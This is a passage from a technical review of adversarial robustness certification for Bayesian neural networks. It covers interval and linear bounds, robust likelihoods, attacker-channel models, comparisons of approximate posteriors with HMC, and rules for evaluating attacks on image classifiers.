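Passing intervals through a network also loses information. If two hidden units both output x and the final score is their difference, the score is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as unrelated and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Wicker and colleagues therefore also used linear bounds, which describe each unit's limits as linear functions of its inputs and are usually tighter.

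They tested both versions on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, using a variational network with 512 hidden units. One requirement was that the network advise descending throughout a certain set of encounters. For this requirement, interval bounds certified a P_safe of at least 0.974 in 136 seconds. Linear bounds raised the lower bound to 0.980 but took 723 seconds.

On MNIST, the certified radius was 0.025 for variational networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for those with two. For a network with two layers of 256 units, P_safe was above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. The bounds were also tight. With 512 units per layer, the average bound was within 5 per cent of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, the radii are small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so the certified region around such an image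 contains no other 8-bit image.

Larger regions are hard to certify because networks have so many weights. If the weights are independent, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sides. To hold 90 per cent of the distribution over a million weights, a single box must extend about 5.3 standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight. The networks in a box that wide can all be safe only if the fitted distribution is very narrow. The method therefore works best on surrogates that understate the posterior's spread, and a low bound may reflect a wide distribution rather than a fragile one.

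### Bounds on the averaged prediction

The 2023 method extends these calculations to upper bounds and decision robustness. For an upper bound on P_safe, it adds up the probabilities of boxes in which every network is unsafe. In the one-weight example, an attack might find that x = 0.8 is the worst input. At that input, all weights between 0 and 1.2 give a score below 1. This box holds 5.5 per cent of the probability, so P_safe is at most 0.945.

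For the averaged prediction, the method bounds the probability of the right class in each weight box and averages these bounds:

averaged probability ≥ Σᵢ P(Jᵢ) min p(y | x, w)

The minimum covers all weights w in box Jᵢ and all inputs x in T, and any probability outside the boxes counts as zero. The bound is valid, but it lets the attacker choose a different input for each box, while a real attacker must choose one input for the whole average. In the earlier example of three networks with different weak points, each network's minimum is 0.1, so the bound on the average is 0.1 instead of the true 0.63. The bound therefore leaves out any protection that comes from networks failing on different inputs, which is the kind we would expect from the argument about cancelling gradients.

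Combined with training for robustness, the method gave useful bounds for a convolutional network with 471,000 weights that distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign. For one speed-limit sign, the averaged probability of the right class stayed above 0.81 under any change of up to 2/255. Wicker and colleagues also certified uncertainty by proving that, for a nonsense sign, neither class could reach a probability of 0.75 within the same limit. This guarantee excludes the confident errors that Gal and Smith's theorem is meant to exclude, but only in the neighbourhood of one image.

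*BNN-DP* (2023) recasts certification as a dynamic program, a calculation that solves a problem in stages, and uses relaxations that are efficient to compute.

### HMC and variational inference on collision avoidance

In 2023, Wicker and colleagues returned to collision avoidance with a system of 40 small Bayesian networks that choose one of five pieces of steering advice. They divided possible encounters into 1.8 million boxes. They report a P_safe above 0.98 in 74 per cent of the boxes and below 0.05 in about 21 per cent. The system was 92 per cent accurate, so it gave correct but fragile advice in roughly 18 per cent of cases. Advice to make the two strongest turns was the least safe, perhaps because those turns had the fewest training examples.

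In a separate comparison, the lower bounds on the averaged prediction were higher on average for HMC than for variational inference. Wicker and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that HMC is more robust, but those findings included results from Carbone and colleagues that did not hold under corrected attacks. The two methods were also not approximating the same posterior, because the prior variance was 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for the variational network.

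The variational bounds that Wicker and colleagues report also cannot have been calculated with both their published settings and their published formula. They give the networks about 5,000 weights and say that they used five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sample. For a single weight, an interval of that width holds at most 98.8 per cent of the probability, so across all the weights the five boxes together hold less than one part in 10²⁶ of the Gaussian. By their formula, the upper and lower bounds should then be almost 1 apart, but they report an average gap of 0.08. Perhaps the code gave the sampled boxes all of the probability, in which case the bounds cover those boxes rather than the full Gaussian.

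Wicker's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), also compared a variational network with an ordinary network of the same architecture and found that the variational network had clearly larger certified radii. This may be a real advantage of variational training, but without certified radii for the exact posterior, there is no reason to say the variational network inherited the advantage from it.

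### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the distribution used to compute it. If that is a variational Gaussian, the certificate guarantees nothing about the exact posterior unless one also knows how much the two distributions differ. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks and the Gaussian covers one of them, with a certified P_safe of 0.98. The posterior's P_safe could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.99, depending on the networks at the other peak.

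The same limit applies to HMC. Both papers on decision robustness treat HMC's output as a finite list of networks and certify the average over that list. This certificate is sufficient if the deployed model always uses the same list, but it does not bound the exact posterior, which includes networks the chain never visited.

The statistical method could in principle be applied to the exact posterior, because it needs only independent draws and makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. But successive HMC samples are correlated, and nobody can confirm that the chains have converged. Cardelli and colleagues' error bound accounts for the limited number of draws, but not for the possibility that they come from the wrong distribution.

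### Putting the worst case into the likelihood

Standard training does not optimize networks to be easy to certify. The usual remedy for ordinary networks is adversarial training, which attacks the training images and trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly. Liu and colleagues' Adv-BNN adapts this method to variational networks, using PGD for the attacks.

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, object that PGD only approximates the worst case, so a network trained this way may fail against other attacks. They proposed a "robust likelihood" that includes the worst case directly:

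L(y | x, w) = λ p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) min p(y | x′, w)

The minimum is over all inputs x′ within η of x. In most experiments, λ was 0.25, so the worst case had three times the weight of the clean image. Suppose one network gives a training image's label a probability of 0.95, which an attacker can lower to 0.10, and another gives it 0.85, which an attacker can lower only to 0.70. The standard likelihood favours the first network by a factor of 1.1. The robust likelihood is 0.31 for the first and 0.74 for the second, so it favours the second by a factor of 2.4.

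Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so a lower bound from interval propagation replaces it. This bound has a gradient, so HMC, SWAG and several variational methods can all use it. The experiments tested five methods on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and input changes of up to 0.1.

With the standard likelihood, certified accuracy was zero for every method, including HMC. HMC withstood PGD better than the others, but Wicker and colleagues warned that a different attack might succeed. A certified accuracy of zero doesn't prove that the networks were vulnerable, because the bounds are loose. Training on PGD attacks instead raised accuracy under PGD to around 80 per cent but left certified accuracy at zero. Training on the interval bound gave similar accuracy under PGD and a certified accuracy of up to 75 per cent.

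Certified accuracy reached 73 per cent on FashionMNIST at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 50 per cent for changes of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit in attack experiments, and accuracy on clean images was only around 60 per cent. Wicker and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best adversarial training of ordinary networks at the time, so it is not evidence that averaging over weights added much.

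The surrogate SWAG had the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If robustness depended on approximating the posterior well, HMC should have done best. The HMC runs are an imperfect test, however, because the chains for the robust likelihood started from trained networks and those for the standard likelihood started from random draws. Even so, changing the likelihood raised certified accuracy from zero to a useful level, which changing the inference method had not done.

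Robust training also raised the networks' entropy on unfamiliar images. Standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more confident about images of house numbers than about familiar photographs, and robust training reversed this for every method except SWAG. However, the formula Wicker and colleagues give averages the entropies of the individual networks, which measures data uncertainty, so the result does not show that the networks disagreed more about unfamiliar images.

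The resulting distribution is not the posterior of the original model, and it may not be a posterior at all. The robust likelihood's label probabilities do not add up to one, although Wicker and colleagues call it a well-defined probability. Suppose a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" 0.95 on the clean image, and an attacker can move this anywhere between 0.10 and 0.95. The worst case for "cat" is 0.10, on an attacked image, while the worst case for "dog" is 0.05, on the clean one. The robust likelihoods are then 0.31 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", which add up to only 0.36. In the framework of Wild and colleagues, the distribution can still be interpreted as the result of combining a prior with a loss that penalises vulnerability, but theorems that assume the labels follow the likelihood no longer apply.

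### Putting the attacker into the model

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, published in October 2025, avoids this problem by describing the attacker with a probability distribution. Its "channel" p(x′ | x, w) gives the probability that an attacker who knows the weights turns the clean input x into x′. For training, the paper assumes that the label depends on the attacked input, so the likelihood becomes an average over possible attacks:

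p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′

These probabilities do add up to one, as long as the attack does not depend on the true label. Bayes' rule then gives a genuine posterior, but for a model whose assumptions differ from the original's. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which one attack has probability one and the weights have a single setting.

The integral is hard to compute, so the paper fits a variational network to a simpler objective that averages the log probabilities. Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and the correct label has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The log of the average probability is −0.69, while the average of the log probabilities is −1.20. The simpler objective therefore penalises the more damaging attack more heavily than the stated model does.

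The table gives results on MNIST for changes with a total length of 2, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 0.07.

| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, PGD (%) | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network, no defence | 96 | 6 | 0.12 | 16.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 2.82 | 14.9 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 67 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
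| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Attacks from a learned network | 96 | 60 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| Inferring the clean input | 89 | 81 | 3.46 | 4.1 |

Adding randomness to the attacks seems to help a great deal, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit. The standard adversarial training used only one-step attacks, which are weaker than the 50-step PGD in the test, while the mixture included PGD itself. Under PGD, every defence also had a worse log loss than the 2.30 that comes from giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10 per cent. The networks were right more often, but they still assigned very high probabilities to many wrong answers.

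The paper's version of PGD+ was weaker than plain PGD against the undefended network, which was 53 per cent accurate under PGD+ and 6 per cent accurate under plain PGD. This version spends half its steps raising the network's entropy, whereas Feng and colleagues lowered it. All of these results are for particular attacks and come without certificates.

The last row of the table comes from a defence that does not change training. It starts from the standard posterior (here, a variational approximation to it) and treats the clean input as unknown. For an attacked image, it averages the network's predictions on the training images, giving more weight to images the attacker was more likely to have turned into the one received. It also gives more weight to networks that make the observed attack more probable. The defence requires the whole training set at prediction time and a formula for the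 attacker's behaviour, which is unavailable for many realistic attacks.

The same paper proves that the sampling rules in Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018), which alternates between simulated attacks and sampled weights, are inconsistent with any single joint distribution. The sampler therefore has no exact posterior to approximate. It may still produce robust networks, but their robustness cannot come from such a posterior.

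## How to test whether a surrogate inherits a property

To show that a surrogate inherits its robustness from the posterior, a researcher has to measure how close the surrogate is to the posterior, attack both models competently, and test whether the robustness depends on that closeness. Researchers have published methods for the first two tasks but few experiments on the third.

### Agreement and total variation

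Izmailov and colleagues compared predictions in two ways. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which the surrogate and the reference predict the same label. Total variation, the distance used earlier, compares the probabilities. At an input x it is

d(x) = ½ Σ |p(c | x) − q(c | x)|

where p is the reference's prediction, q is the surrogate's, and the sum runs over the classes c.

The earlier comparison of HMC with seven other methods on CIFAR-10 gave total variation on clean images. The table adds agreement, and the total variation that Izmailov and colleagues measured on corrupted images. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two, which roughly indicates the best score a surrogate could get.

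| Method | Agreement, clean (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two | 94.0 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Momentum and cyclical steps | 92.7 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| Langevin dynamics with momentum | 92.0 | 79.0 | 0.203 |
| Langevin dynamics | 91.5 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Cyclical steps, rescaled | 91.0 | 79.7 | 0.205 |
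| Mean-field variational | 88.8 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Ordinary network | 85.5 | 72.0 | 0.334 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are clear, but the order in the middle depends on the measure. On corrupted images, the deep ensemble agrees with HMC more often than plain Langevin dynamics does, but its probabilities are further from HMC's. Izmailov and colleagues write that on clean images the ensemble was closer to HMC in total variation than both of the simpler Langevin samplers. However, the distances they report are 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 and 0.109 for the samplers, which puts the ensemble further away.

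A surrogate can also be well calibrated without being close to HMC. The deep ensemble and the variational network were the best calibrated methods on clean images, but both were more confident than HMC, which tended to be less confident than its accuracy justified. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against judging true Bayesian networks by the performance of stochastic-gradient samplers or mean-field approximations.

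### The 2021 competition

Entrants in a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference had to match HMC's predictions instead of maximising accuracy, and all had to use the same architecture for a given task. The smaller of the two tracks used CIFAR-10, and the larger added photographs of retinas, other small medical images (MedMNIST), and regression problems with a gap in the training inputs.

In *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, the organisers tell entrants that they may use data augmentation but that the HMC sampler did not. Augmentation could therefore make an entry more accurate while moving it further from the HMC target.

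*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the scores of the three best methods. The regression column gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one predictive distribution into the other.

| Method | CIFAR-10: agreement (%) | Total variation | MedMNIST: agreement (%) | Total variation | Regression: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
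| Multi-IVON, several variational fits | 78.7 | 0.198 | 88.4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| MultiSWAG with Langevin sampling | 77.8 | 0.219 | 89.0 | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3 | 0.210 | 87.5 | 0.107 | 0.116 |

Even the winner chose a different label from HMC on more than 20% of CIFAR-10 images. The runner-up was slightly closer to HMC than the winner was on MedMNIST, so no method was closest on every task.

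*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the competition drew hundreds of submissions and that every winning entry covered several regions of the posterior. It concludes that deep ensembles should not count as a "non-Bayesian" alternative to approximations confined to one region. The results support covering several regions, but the theory of deep ensembles shows that a method can come close to HMC's predictions without converging to the posterior.

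The organisers also argue that if approximate inference works correctly, we can expect more reliable deployment in many settings. The argument holds only for properties the posterior itself has, and high accuracy on corrupted photographs does not seem to be one of them.

### What an average distance can hide

Suppose there are three classes. At a typical input, the exact posterior predictive is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the surrogate's prediction is (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The total variation distance between them is 0.15, and both models choose the first class. At one attacked input, the exact prediction is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and the surrogate's is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The distance is now 0.55, and the surrogate chooses the second class.

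If one test input in a hundred is like this, the average distance rises only from 0.150 to 0.154. That change would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, even though the two models' entropies move in opposite directions under attack. The exact model's entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, so a detector based on entropy could reject the attacked input. The surrogate's entropy falls from 0.86 to 0.39 nats, and the same detector would accept it.

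An average only loosely limits how often large differences can occur. The best average on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.099, would still allow a distance of 0.55 on up to 18 per cent of them. If d(x) is the distance at a single input x, and the reference's leading class is ahead of every other class by more than 2d(x), the surrogate must choose the same label at x. Measuring d(x) at the attacked inputs is therefore more useful than averaging it over a standard test set.

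Neither measure captures disagreement among the sampled networks, either. A pair of networks with "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as a pair that both give 0.5, so the total variation between the averages is zero even though only the first pair disagrees. Testing a claim that a surrogate inherits epistemic uncertainty therefore requires comparing mutual information directly.

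### Seven rules for attacking a Bayesian model

Comparing the two models under attack also requires attacks that work equally well on both. Feng and colleagues drew up seven rules after correcting the code behind earlier claims of robustness.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use the strongest suitable attack, aimed at the loss of the averaged prediction | Averaging the networks' separate losses, or attacking only one sampled network |
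| Apply the softmax only once | Flattened probabilities, which weaken the attack |
| Fix the normalisation layers but leave dropout and other random parts on | A detector that recognises attacked images from the averages of their batch |
| Watch the size of the gradients throughout | Counting an attack as a failure when rounding has turned its gradient into zero |
| Increase the permitted change until the model breaks | Taking misleading gradients for robustness |
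| If PGD fails, try a stronger standard set of attacks, such as AutoAttack | Relying on the failure of a single attack |
| Design the attack for the whole system, including any use of uncertainty | Testing the labels of a system that also relies on rejecting inputs |

Increasing the permitted change tests the attack, because a large enough change can turn any image into any other. If a model still appears robust at that point, the attack has failed to find changes that exist. If the attack still fails on the full model, Feng and colleagues suggest attacking one network with weights drawn from the posterior, or a few fixed samples. This removes the randomness that may have interfered with the attack.

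Feng and colleagues again found the double softmax and the averaging of separate gradients in the code of Wicker, Chen and colleagues, who put the worst case into the likelihood. That code gave HMC a robust accuracy of 40 per cent on FashionMNIST, but Feng and colleagues expect about 6 per cent after correction. They also cite a 2019 comment by Zimmermann on Adv-BNN, the adversarially trained variational network, whose robustness fell considerably when he averaged the attack's gradients over several sampled networks.

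The rules make it harder to mistake a weak attack's failure for robustness in the model. Finding where any remaining robustness comes from also requires comparing the surrogate with a reference.

### A comparison in six steps

The steps below combine published practice with procedures inferred from it.

1. Fix the architecture, training data, prior, likelihood and temperature for both models. This is published practice, and the 2021 competition is the clearest example. Without this step, a difference between the models may have nothing to do with the quality of the approximation. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained HMC on a sixth of the MNIST images that the surrogates received.

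2. Check that the sampler has converged. Comparing several chains by their predictions is published practice. It is an inference that the check should also cover the property under study, by attacking each chain separately and comparing the results. If one chain has a robust accuracy of 20 per cent and another 60, their average is not a trustworthy reference. The chains' starting points matter too. In an experiment in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), every HMC chain began at the optimum of a mean-field variational fit, to help it find a region of high probability quickly. This is reasonable for studying the shape of one region, but a short chain that starts at the surrogate's solution may make the surrogate look closer to the posterior than it is.

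3. Measure the property on the reference before looking at the surrogate. Researchers already measure properties of HMC, but using the result to decide whether to continue is an inference from the definition of inheritance. If the reference lacks the property, the remaining steps can only help to explain where else the surrogate gets it.

4. Match clean accuracy and the number of networks averaged. Izmailov and colleagues averaged 720 networks for HMC, 50 for the deep ensemble and 900 for Langevin dynamics, so the methods also differed in how much averaging they did. Feng and colleagues used 100 samples in their evaluations, and their small networks had almost the same clean accuracy on MNIST. Treating both as deliberate controls is an inference from the finding that accuracy and averaging bring benefits of their own. Successive HMC samples resemble one another, so 100 of them may be worth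 fewer than 100 independent networks.

5. Attack each model directly, then test it on the adversarial inputs made against the other. Direct attacks are published practice, and Yuan and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks through copies. Exchanging inputs between a surrogate and its reference is inferred from such work. Suppose the reference keeps 60 per cent accuracy under a direct attack but 30 per cent on inputs made against the surrogate. Its robust accuracy is then at most 30 per cent, and the direct attack was too weak. The fairest score counts an image as safe only if the model withstands both attacks.

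6. Improve the approximation and see whether the property follows. Gal and Smith did something similar when they pooled several dropout networks and found fewer regions of false confidence, but pooling also increased the number of separately trained networks. An inferred version keeps the total at 100 samples and draws them from one variational fit, then from two, five and ten. If the surrogate inherits the property, its score should move towards the reference's score as the predictions get closer.

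The last step needs a control, because ten separate fits are also more varied than one. One possible control, again an inference, is to run the reference sampler at temperatures below and above 1. If detection of attacked images keeps improving as the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1 to 3, the improvement follows the spread of the networks rather than their closeness to the posterior, since networks sampled at 3 are further from the posterior than those sampled at 1. If detection is best near 1, inheritance is more plausible, although the best temperature could also fall there by chance.

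Feng and colleagues' comparison comes close to following the first five steps, but their chains were short, the training sets differed, and they did not exchange adversarial inputs. They leave attacks from models without access to the posterior to future work.

### When no reference exists

The main obstacle to this comparison is that nobody can compute a reliable reference posterior for most networks in use. Feng and colleagues limited HMC to a network with 100,000 weights and left open whether larger networks sampled with HMC would be more robust. Some useful models are small enough for HMC. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) compares HMC with variational inference, last-layer Laplace, dropout and deep ensembles on an astronomical task. For larger models, researchers have several partial remedies.

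Gaussian processes give the exact posterior for infinitely wide networks in regression, so convergence is not in doubt. They are the best choice for testing premises such as the claim that uncertainty rises between clusters of data. Feng and colleagues point out that even a Gaussian process needs approximations for classification and for data sets with more than a few tens of thousands of points. Images also usually require a separate network to extract features. In these cases, the Gaussian process used as the reference is itself a surrogate.

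A last-layer posterior is another option. If every layer but the last is fixed, classification becomes logistic regression on the extracted features. With a Gaussian prior, the log posterior then has a single peak, so a sampler cannot get stuck in the wrong region. With 512 features and ten classes, there are only 5,130 weights to sample, including the biases. Researchers can then test whether a Laplace or variational approximation preserves the robustness of that posterior. But the last-layer posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features, and many attacks work by changing the features, so the result may not carry over to a network in which all the weights are uncertain.

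Newer samplers work on much larger models. Sommer and Rügamer recommend testing methods on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights, between toy problems and the largest models. They cite a network with 73 million weights that had a log loss of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 after sampling, compared with 0.56 for stochastic weight averaging. The lower loss shows that sampling can improve predictions at that size, but not that the samples represent the posterior.

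Starting many chains in different places does not solve this. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2022), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, explain that samplers have difficulty moving between separate regions, and that the regions' relative weights are hard to work out even after the important regions have been found. In the earlier example, two regions have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Running one chain in each and weighting them equally gives 0.60 instead of 0.78. Yao and colleagues propose stacking, which chooses the weights for good prediction. That can produce a better forecast, but it does not estimate what the exact posterior would predict.

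A practical test would be to run the newer samplers and HMC on a network small enough for both, compare their predictions at attacked inputs, and move to larger networks only if the predictions match. Agreement on the small network would still not guarantee agreement on larger ones.

Stopping rules can reduce the computation, but they do not test convergence. If L(w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the validation labels, and w₁ is the trained setting from which a chain starts, the rule of Sommer and colleagues multiplies the ratios

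E = [L(w₂)/L(w₁)] × [L(w₃)/L(w₁)] × …

and stops when E reaches 100, for a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm. If every sample made the validation labels three times as probable as the starting network did, sampling would stop after five. The guarantee assumes independent samples, which a chain only approximates. On CIFAR-10, the rule needed 10 to 60 times fewer samples than the full chains but did not match their predictions. A chain can pass this test without ever leaving the region where it started, so the rule is useful for deciding whether sampling is worthwhile but not for certifying a reference.

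### Synthetic data and a check on the reference

Synthetic data offer the strongest check on a reference, because the researcher can make the model correct by construction. They draw a network from the prior, use it to label inputs, and give the data to both the sampler and the surrogate. Hülskamp and colleagues state the identity that makes this useful. Averaged over data sets drawn this way,

log loss of q − log loss of the exact posterior = average KL(exact ‖ q)

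for any predictor q. The right side is never negative, so no surrogate can beat the exact posterior on average. If one does beat the supposed reference by more than chance, the reference is not exact. This has happened in practice. Hülskamp and colleagues note that in an earlier study of prior-data fitted networks, the sampler used as a reference predicted worse than the network it was meant to judge.

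With the identity, a researcher can also rank surrogates without a reference. Suppose the exact probability of "cat" is 0.78, and two surrogates give 0.86 and 0.60. Their expected log losses are 0.550 and 0.600, against 0.527 for the exact prediction. The gap of 0.050 between the surrogates' losses equals the difference in their divergence from the exact prediction, and the researcher can estimate it from labels alone.

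This could be extended to attacks, although that is an inference. The attack would have to use the model's predicted label, as PGD+ does, because the true label carries information about the network that produced it. The known network could then relabel each attacked input, which would also show whether the attack changed the correct answer.

Hülskamp and colleagues used small Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 16 units to label their synthetic tables, and ran 24 chains per task as a reference. As expected, the reference predicted slightly better than the prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The PFNs were close to it on average but deviated more on table sizes that were rare in their training. Comparing several trained PFNs with one another would have missed the part of this error that they shared.

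These tests are limited because synthetic problems differ from real ones. Hülskamp and colleagues could not compute a reference for the more realistic priors that current models of this kind use. A test on synthetic data can reveal a defect in a surrogate, but passing it shows only that the surrogate works for the prior, size and kinds of input tested.
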